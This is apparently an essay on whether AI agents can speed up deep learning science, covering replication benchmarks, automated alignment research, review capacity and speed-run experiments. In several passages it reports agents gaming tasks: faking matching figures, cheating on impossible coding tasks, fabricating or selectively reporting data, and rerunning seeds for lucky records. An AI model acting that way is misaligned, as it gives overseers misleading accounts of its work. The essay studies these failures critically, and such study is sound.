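Replica is a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. It has 60 minutes and one seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and recreate the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

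To grade the attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A judge running on GPT-5.5 then spent up to ten minutes inspecting the agent's code, its logs and the original figure. It scored five things from 0 to 1: how closely the figures matched, how well the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted honestly. The overall score was the average of these five scores.

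Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. But it had trained on the machine-learning tasks, so only the science tasks were new to it. On those, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Faraday reproduced more of the experiments, supported the claims better and matched the figures more closely. It only equalled Claude on honesty and on implementing the right experiment.

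The same judge graded Faraday during training and in the final test, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and people, 0.30 between two people, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. A score of 0.19 means that, if there were no ties, the judge and a person would put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most.

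Experts also preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, and they say the result doesn't show that people prefer Faraday's work on average.

An agent can produce a matching figure without doing the experiment. One task was to train small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to generate a regular on-off signal. Codex, working alone, used the starting weights and extra loss terms to push the network towards the signal, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result. When Faraday did the task, its coding tool tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. In another task, an agent was supposed to learn skills in a game and apply them to new problems. Claude gave it a ready-made library of skills, so the figure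 was not evidence that the agent had learned them.

Even an agent that honestly reproduces a paper's result may repeat the original mistake, because it follows the paper's description of the experiment. A matching result also confirms only the observation, not any explanation of it.

A failed replication is also weak evidence against a finding. Falck and colleagues are confident in several of the results that Faraday failed to replicate. An agent with an hour and a fraction of a GPU may have scaled the experiment down too far to reproduce the result.

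### When convincing work misleads

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents' alignment research can look convincing and be badly wrong even if no agent intends to mislead anyone. They consider a plan in which agents help to show that the next, more capable AI system is safe, and that system then helps to assess its successor.

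Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. For example, researchers can't safely observe how a dangerous system would behave with real power, so they have to decide how much an honesty test reveals about it. Agents trained on flawed judgements of such work will make mistakes, and these will tend to be ones that people miss.

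Combining evidence from several studies can go wrong even if each study is careful. Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if their errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%.

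Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's for five reasons, which apply to deep learning findings to different degrees:

- Agents produce more research, which means more errors in total and less time to review each study. This applies fully, because agents can run small experiments very quickly.
- Agents share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated. This applies fully as well, especially when one model proposes, tests and reviews an explanation.
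- Training on human approval selects for errors that people overlook. This matters for interpretations, but less for predictions about new training runs, which can fail however convincing they sounded.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a language model that it is taking a test. This matters in experiments on language models, but a network that only adds numbers can't read file names.
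- Agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. This applies least at present, and an explanation nobody can follow would fall short of the theory Simon and colleagues want, which people should be able to read.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how agents can mislead without trying to when they analyse data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, such as that immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

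The two groups reached opposite conclusions, even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find. The groups' results were nearly the same in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 found none in 31. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as readers of a paper usually do, but not the 99 alternatives.

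The same could happen in a study of grokking. An agent that expects compression to explain grokking could try several measures of compression, training lengths and definitions of "generalised", each of which might be reasonable by itself, and then report the combination that best fits that explanation.

However, there are good replies to Bowkis and colleagues in deep learning science. Miao and colleagues' agents had a fixed dataset, but a deep learning researcher can keep all the choices the same and train new networks. A pattern that depended on lucky choices should then usually disappear.

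Mistakes in the empirical science of deep learning are also less dangerous than mistakes in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work corrects errors in most fields, but they think alignment is different because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A wrong theory of grokking mostly wastes researchers' time. But someone still has to run the right experiment to correct it, and if a developer used the theory to argue that a system was safe, the concern about alignment would fully apply.

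It is also uncertain whether agents' errors are harder to spot than people's. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect this, but no measurements. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. This is good evidence that agents reward hack, but cheating is easy to recognise when the task is known to be impossible.

### How much people can read

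Software companies already have more AI output than people can review carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many proposed code changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

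| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

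He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That is less reassuring for research. People often notice bad code because it breaks something they use, but a false finding about grokking can go unnoticed until somebody tries to build on it.

Suppose a person needs four hours to check one study carefully. Checking all 1,000 studies in the first example would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Checking only the 34 findings that survive one independent replication would take about 136 hours. At $150 an hour, each check would cost $600, compared with $33 for the experiment. It therefore makes sense to run cheap automatic tests first and have people check the findings that survive.

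Some researchers already read little of what their agents write. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, any release that depends on the work would have to wait.

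Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But Bodkin and colleagues don't require people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands. In deep learning science, that explanation is often the finding itself, so auditors would have to ask about it too.

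### Practices that help

Researchers can require agents to commit to a plan before seeing results, as Sakana's Agentic Scientist does. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents reanalysed 324 finance papers in many different ways. One agent had to finalise the full list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them. No agent checked its own work, and a script checked the files after every step. In a study of grokking, the plan could state the prediction, the number of seeds and the length of training.

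Researchers can also hold back a setting, such as a type of network or a task, that the agent never sees while developing its explanation. Like any test set, it is a fair test only once. A second agent, preferably built on another company's model, can write its own code from a plain description of the experiment, which makes it less likely to repeat a bug in the original code. If the whole system still reports a discovery when researchers give it shuffled data, something is wrong with it.

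Full logs, including those of failed experiments, show how many tests an agent ran, and so how easily its successes could be luck.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs help. It tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task that the underlying models couldn't have memorised. Both systems favoured experiments with good test results when choosing what to report. Both also sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the supplied data without mentioning it in the paper. When a language model looked for such problems using only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 74% when it had the logs and code.

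Logs of every attempt also let readers check how unusual the reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme. If 3 out of 100 analyses do, m is 0.03, and readers should suspect that somebody picked a favourable one. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of human researchers' analyses of the immigration data fell in the most extreme 5% of the alternatives. But agents have to generate the alternatives, so the m-value would not reveal a choice that they all make.

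People can't read thousands of logs. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, especially informative results. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original studies from those results alone, and its accuracy would measure how well they summarize the research. This measure wouldn't reveal an error shared by all the original studies, but people would have far fewer results to check for one.

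## Would research on making AI more capable speed up just as much?

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems perform better or cost less, will probably speed up at least as much as deep learning science. It can use the same agents, and it has clearer measures of success and more money. Experiments on small networks involve less waiting for compute, which favours deep learning science, but capabilities researchers can run them too. If capabilities research speeds up much more, people will have more powerful AI systems without a matching gain in understanding them.

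### The same agents with clearer scores

An agent that can write a script to study grokking can also write one that lowers a language model's loss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rate on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. In this benchmark, a model has to rerun everything using the code and data behind a published paper. Any field whose experiments are computer programs benefits from that skill.

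AI researchers already use agents more than most scientists do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on a study by Anthropic, AI and machine-learning researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of research sessions with Claude Code. Across all fields, coming up with research ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1% of researchers' time but accounts for only 2.1% of those sessions. The figures don't separate capabilities research from deep learning science, but in both, agents probably do more of the analysis than of the work of choosing what to study.

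The clearest difference is in how results are scored. When Imbue's Catalyst works on training a language model, it judges an agent's interpretation of the experiments partly by training a model as the agent advises and measuring the result. It had no such measurement for its explanations of the clustering neurons.

Companies also have more reason to pay for capabilities research than for the science of deep learning, because they can sell a better model, while a correct theory of grokking may never earn any money.

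### Autoresearch and nanochat

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple set-up for automated hill-climbing (Karpathy, 2026). An agent edits the training code for the small language model nanochat, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit only if the result improves. People write the agent's instructions but don't touch the code. The agent can try up to 96 edits in eight hours.

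In Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to the software company Verdent. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (11%). About one experiment in 35 produced an improvement, which is good enough when each takes a few minutes. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the changes, which the agent found on a 12-layer model, also worked on a 24-layer one.

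Karpathy was impressed that an agent could run the whole loop, but according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), he didn't consider the improvements novel or groundbreaking research. Some people compared autoresearch to AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good network designs and settings. Fortune (2026) explains that AutoML usually relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can read papers, form hypotheses and write any code. Karpathy called one older method "totally useless by comparison". Comparing the agent with a search that made 700 random edits to the same code would show how much the agent's reasoning adds.

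Imbue used Catalyst on the same five-minute task. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Imbue reports that the score reached 0.9361 after 340 experiments and was still improving when the run stopped. It claims that Catalyst improved the model three times as much as a regular autoresearch agent did, but this compares Imbue's own run with the average of three runs that another company reported. For a fairer comparison, Imbue also ran Catalyst with the same model, hardware and prompts but its evolutionary part switched off, and that version also did worse than the full system.

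The simpler version got stuck because its agent concluded that it had tried every idea. The agent then reran the same script with new random seeds to try to get a record by luck. Imbue often sees agents fail to revise earlier conclusions, and has seen them read a plot as support for their hypothesis when the plot contradicted it or the experiment was faulty. Catalyst therefore keeps several competing interpretations of the results, each with its own research plan. Agents gather data in nine rounds out of ten. In the tenth, they update some of the interpretations, branch off alternatives, and score them by the resulting model's performance and the plan's novelty. As the number of interpretations grows, each new result goes to only some of them, so a misleading experiment can't affect them all.

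Deep learning scientists could use most of this design. But they couldn't rely on its score, because a training script can work well for a reason its author has misunderstood, as happened in The AI Scientist's paper on diffusion models.

Catalyst's 340 experiments would take about 28 GPU-hours, which would cost $57 at $2 an hour. Language model fees would be extra, and Imbue warns that they can be high. Capabilities research at this scale is therefore nearly as cheap as the $33 grokking study.

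Engineering can also raise a score without any new idea about learning. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents different specialities, such as data or optimisation, and let them improve three training programs in 1,197 trials. No human chose or repaired a trial during the search. The agents raised nanochat's score on a group of language tests from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a gain of 38.7%. Part of the gain came when one agent found a slow step in the model's attention calculation, and replacing it freed up time that later agents used to train on more text.

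The other two gains were much smaller. Training an image classifier took 4.59% less time, and the loss of a size-limited language model fell by 0.81%. On the language model, agents that could read the results of earlier trials reduced the loss by 0.73% in 200 trials, compared with 0.33% for agents that couldn't. Ning and colleagues say the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as original as the transformer.

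### The NanoGPT speed runs

In the NanoGPT speed run, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to 4o4-ai, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In 2025, researchers were still asking whether agents could reproduce such records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents 19 tasks, each starting from the previous record's script, with optional hints.

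METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to both an agent and a person. All four agents were built specifically for research, and METR describes their contributions so far as relatively shallow.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for agents, tested agents on a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun. The goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and related settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, did about 10,000 runs in two weeks. They used around 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $28,000 at $2 an hour. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record of 2,990.

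The agents depended heavily on people to reach that result. They could read other competitors' submissions, and they took several parts of their best methods from them. When Prime Intellect tried accepting only ideas that passed a novelty check, none improved on the baseline. Its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules. Claude often declared the search exhausted and stopped, while Codex could spend hours tuning the same few settings.

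Some of the agents' mistakes would also spoil a scientific study. They didn't always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer, so they may have rejected good ones. They added components far more often than they checked whether the old ones still helped.

In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger test without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight GPUs. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed human record was 2,600. To count as a new record, a method had to reach the target on average over eight runs with fixed seeds, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. These are some of the results:

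| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect also launched several runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so these results come from good runs. Fable 5's run took 8.7 days.

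GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's submissions and had far more time and compute. Lack of access to those submissions therefore explains only part of the difference. Fable 5's result is impressive because it found its improvements without seeing the recent human records. But no model produced a fundamentally new method, and every successful technique resembled something already in the literature.

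Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results with more seeds and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement of the random variation instead of trusting the slightly wrong figure in its instructions. Deep learning scientists need the same habits, so agents that improve at speed runs should also become more useful to them.

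One of Kimi K3's experiments shows where the two kinds of research differ. Muon, the agents' starting optimizer, adjusts each update so that it changes the weights about equally strongly in every direction. The usual calculation is approximate and gives strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, where 1 would be exact. Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought them within 0.1% of 1, at least in high-precision arithmetic. But the loss rose slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so the agent dropped the idea.

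That was a reasonable decision in a speed run, but a scientist would want to know why a more exact adjustment didn't help, and whether the difference was real. The margin for new records implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs of the same method, so if each figure comes from one run, a difference of 0.0021 could easily be chance. Repeating the comparison with many seeds might reveal something about how Muon works, but it probably wouldn't win the speed run.

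It is also unclear how cost-effective agents are. METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speed run costs $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, an agent with a $10,000 budget would need to improve the speed run by about 4% to match people, ignoring what people spend on GPUs.

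### What AI companies report

A speed run is a small part of capabilities research. Evidence about the rest comes mostly from the companies that do it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes their disclosures as voluntary and patchy, and says the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a task in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Anthropic reports that Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The task suits agents unusually well because it is scored and gives quick feedback, so these results don't show that Anthropic's research became anything like 52 times faster.

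Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share was 26% in August 2026. Anthropic's own post on measuring the pace of AI development puts it at under 1% in February and notes that Anthropic's models made the ratings. A large share doesn't imply a large speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster.

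OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. In July, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where OpenAI reports its tests of the model, doesn't mention this.

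Anthropic's model development as a whole has sped up much less than its training code. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In November, METR published an outside estimate based on internal data and staff interviews. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and concluded that growth in compute didn't explain the change.

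METR's estimate is the best available figure for capabilities research at one company, but it could be too high. The index behind it measures easily verified tasks, on which agents tend to do best, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

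Some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. People often misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work, but even if these estimates are right, the overall gain could be much smaller. If half of a project goes 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the project finishes only about 1.8 times faster. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

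The acceleration could also compound, because more capable models make better research agents. Cunningham and colleagues study this feedback loop, which a shortage of compute could still limit. Deep learning scientists would benefit too, whenever they could use the new models. But developers can train agents directly on tasks with reliable scores, so each round may improve the skills needed for capabilities research more than the ability to recognise a good explanation.

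### Less waiting for compute

The best reason to expect deep learning science to speed up more than capabilities research is that small experiments finish quickly. Suppose agents make everything except the runs themselves ten times faster. A project then speeds up 2.7 times if runs took up 30% of its time, but only 1.4 times if they took up 70%. These shares are illustrative, but a study of modular addition could easily fall below 30%, and a project to improve the training of large language models could exceed 70%.

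Small experiments have this advantage whatever their purpose. Karpathy's agent tested its ideas in five-minute runs, and the improvements carried over to a model twice as deep. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speed run, and the developers of two large language models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, later used it, according to 4o4-ai. Capabilities researchers can therefore do much of their exploring on small models too.

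Researchers who want to make AI more capable eventually have to test whether an improvement works at full scale, because that is where it has to be useful. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods from its speed runs would be useful in real training. But a scientist who wants to explain grokking in a small network can do the whole project on that network, unless the explanation is also meant to cover large language models.

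Deep learning science that studies small networks could speed up more than research on making AI more capable, if agents can do most of the thinking. Otherwise, the time people spend choosing questions and interpreting results may cancel out the advantage.

### Comparison with alignment research

There is an older debate about whether agents will speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. Much of it is about how easily anyone can tell good work from bad, which matters just as much for deep learning science.

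The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that come true. In conceptual research, experiments and formal proofs help little, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and he is optimistic about automating that part because people have a good record of evaluating it. The automated researchers could then help find ways to evaluate conceptual work.

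He also points out that capabilities research and other sciences have their own evaluation problems, which slow their automation too. Companies have strong reasons to solve these problems, and deep learning science could use the solutions.

One reply is that capabilities research will always be easier to grade. Even when a single idea looks doubtful, a company can eventually measure whether its AI earns more money, and it can try another idea if that one fails. Checking whether an AI system is aligned may depend on human judgement, which can be wrong, and some mistakes could be impossible to undo. Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

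Critics also doubt that normal science is as easy to evaluate as he suggests, because an experiment may not measure what it is meant to measure. A person can usually check a mistake of this kind if an agent points it out, but can't easily check an agent's report that nothing was missed. Deep learning science has the same problem. The count of weights in the AI Scientist's compression paper was a poor measure of compression, and an agent has to notice such a flaw before it can run a better experiment.

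*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post from January 2026, scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven criteria. A higher score means that automation should help more. The table gives the scores for interpretability, the area closest to deep learning science, and the averages for the two groups.

| Criterion | Weight | Interpretability | Safety average | Capabilities average |
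|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Companies' incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 5.21 | 6.45 |

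The post concludes that most capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. The exception is research on better algorithms for pre-training (the main training of a language model), which scores only 5.37 because it needs so much compute.

The scores are rough. They combine the author's judgements, after about a week's work, with ratings from three AI models. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If compute counted twice as much, the safety average would be 5.9 and the capabilities average 6.0. One reader objected that the post assumes capabilities research needs less taste, and cited the invention of the transformer as an example of progress that needed a lot. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if further progress depended on a different approach to AI.

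Deep learning science would probably score higher than interpretability for feedback, because people can test predictions by training new small networks. Changing interpretability's feedback score from 3.88 to 6, with its other scores unchanged, would raise its weighted average to 6.15, close to the 6.21 for post-training methods. The 6 is a guess, and it would be too high for questions such as which phenomena are worth explaining.

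*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes researchers can safely observe. By contrast, a developer training an AI system to make money could first grade it on the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Each step measures the goal more directly but risks more, and even the last risk may be acceptable. No one can safely find out whether a superintelligent system is aligned by releasing it and watching what happens. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether the work looks good to human evaluators, and agents could learn to pass those tests without solving the problem.

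According to the note, a central disagreement is how much researchers can learn about much more capable models from experiments on today's models. If AI systems improve gradually, researchers can check their methods on each generation before moving on to the next, but after a sudden jump, the earlier experiments may be poor evidence about the new systems.

Deep learning science can get feedback about as safely as capabilities research can, but the feedback is less direct, because no measurement of a network shows how good an explanation is. Most deep learning science is what Carlsmith calls normal science. It should be harder to automate than work that only has to raise a score, but easier than alignment research that can't rely on experiments. Choosing what to explain is closer to conceptual research.

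### Why the two fields can't be fully separated

Good explanations of how networks learn often help people build better networks. A company can use a scaling law to decide how large a model to train, and a theory of hyperparameters to tune settings on small networks. Both reduce the number of large experiments needed, so companies with expensive experiments save the most.

Research on making AI more capable can also help the science of deep learning. Muon began as an attempt to train a small model faster, and deep learning science now has to explain why it works so well. Catalyst's nanochat runs and Prime Intellect's speed runs produce records of hundreds or thousands of controlled changes to a network. Most people will use these records to find better settings, but scientists could search them for patterns that need explaining.

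Some research on the science of deep learning doesn't make AI more capable. Discovering ungrokking didn't improve any model, and many facts about modular addition may never be useful to a company. But it is hard to predict which explanations will be useful, so a policy of funding only harmless questions would sometimes fail, and it would also exclude some of the best science.

Speeding up deep learning science will probably speed up capabilities research somewhat too. It could still improve understanding more than capabilities if the explanations it produces help people predict and control AI systems more than they help companies improve them.

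### What could favour understanding

The January post proposes that AI companies commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research, and use each new model for that research for a month before applying it to capabilities. Companies could do the same for deep learning science. Research on small networks would need very little compute. A hundred GPUs running for a year could complete about 52,000 studies the size of the $33 grokking study. If each study took four hours to check, people would need about 210,000 hours to check them all, or 100 years of full-time work.

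For this kind of research, paying people to choose questions and check findings would help more than reserving extra GPUs. Reserved GPUs matter much more for research on large language models, where one experiment can use as much compute as thousands of small ones. A month's early access to a new model would help most when the model can do a kind of research that its predecessor couldn't.

Funders can also make the science easier for agents. The January post recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with measurable results, writing detailed research proposals for agents to carry out, and publishing failed experiments. In deep learning science, a funder could offer a prize for the theory that best predicts a set of unpublished training runs. That would give agents a clearer goal, although someone would still have to choose runs that distinguish real explanations from formulas that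 merely fit the data. The post acknowledges that public tools and proposals may also help capabilities researchers.

The choice of questions affects who benefits. A study of how to set the learning rate for a larger model is immediately useful to a company, while a study of when a network will lose an ability it has learned may do more to help people predict how AI systems will behave. Researchers who mainly want understanding can favour the second kind of question, though some of the answers will also improve training.

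Developers could also restrict what their models do. Anthropic has reportedly limited the AI research abilities of Claude Fable 5, yet Fable 5 did better than every other model in Prime Intellect's speed runs. The limits may have targeted other kinds of work, but the result suggests that they allowed a lot of capabilities research. Tighter limits would probably also obstruct deep learning science, because a script that tests how weight decay affects grokking looks much like one that tunes weight decay to improve a product. A developer could instead give approved scientists fuller access, but would then have to decide whose research counts as science.
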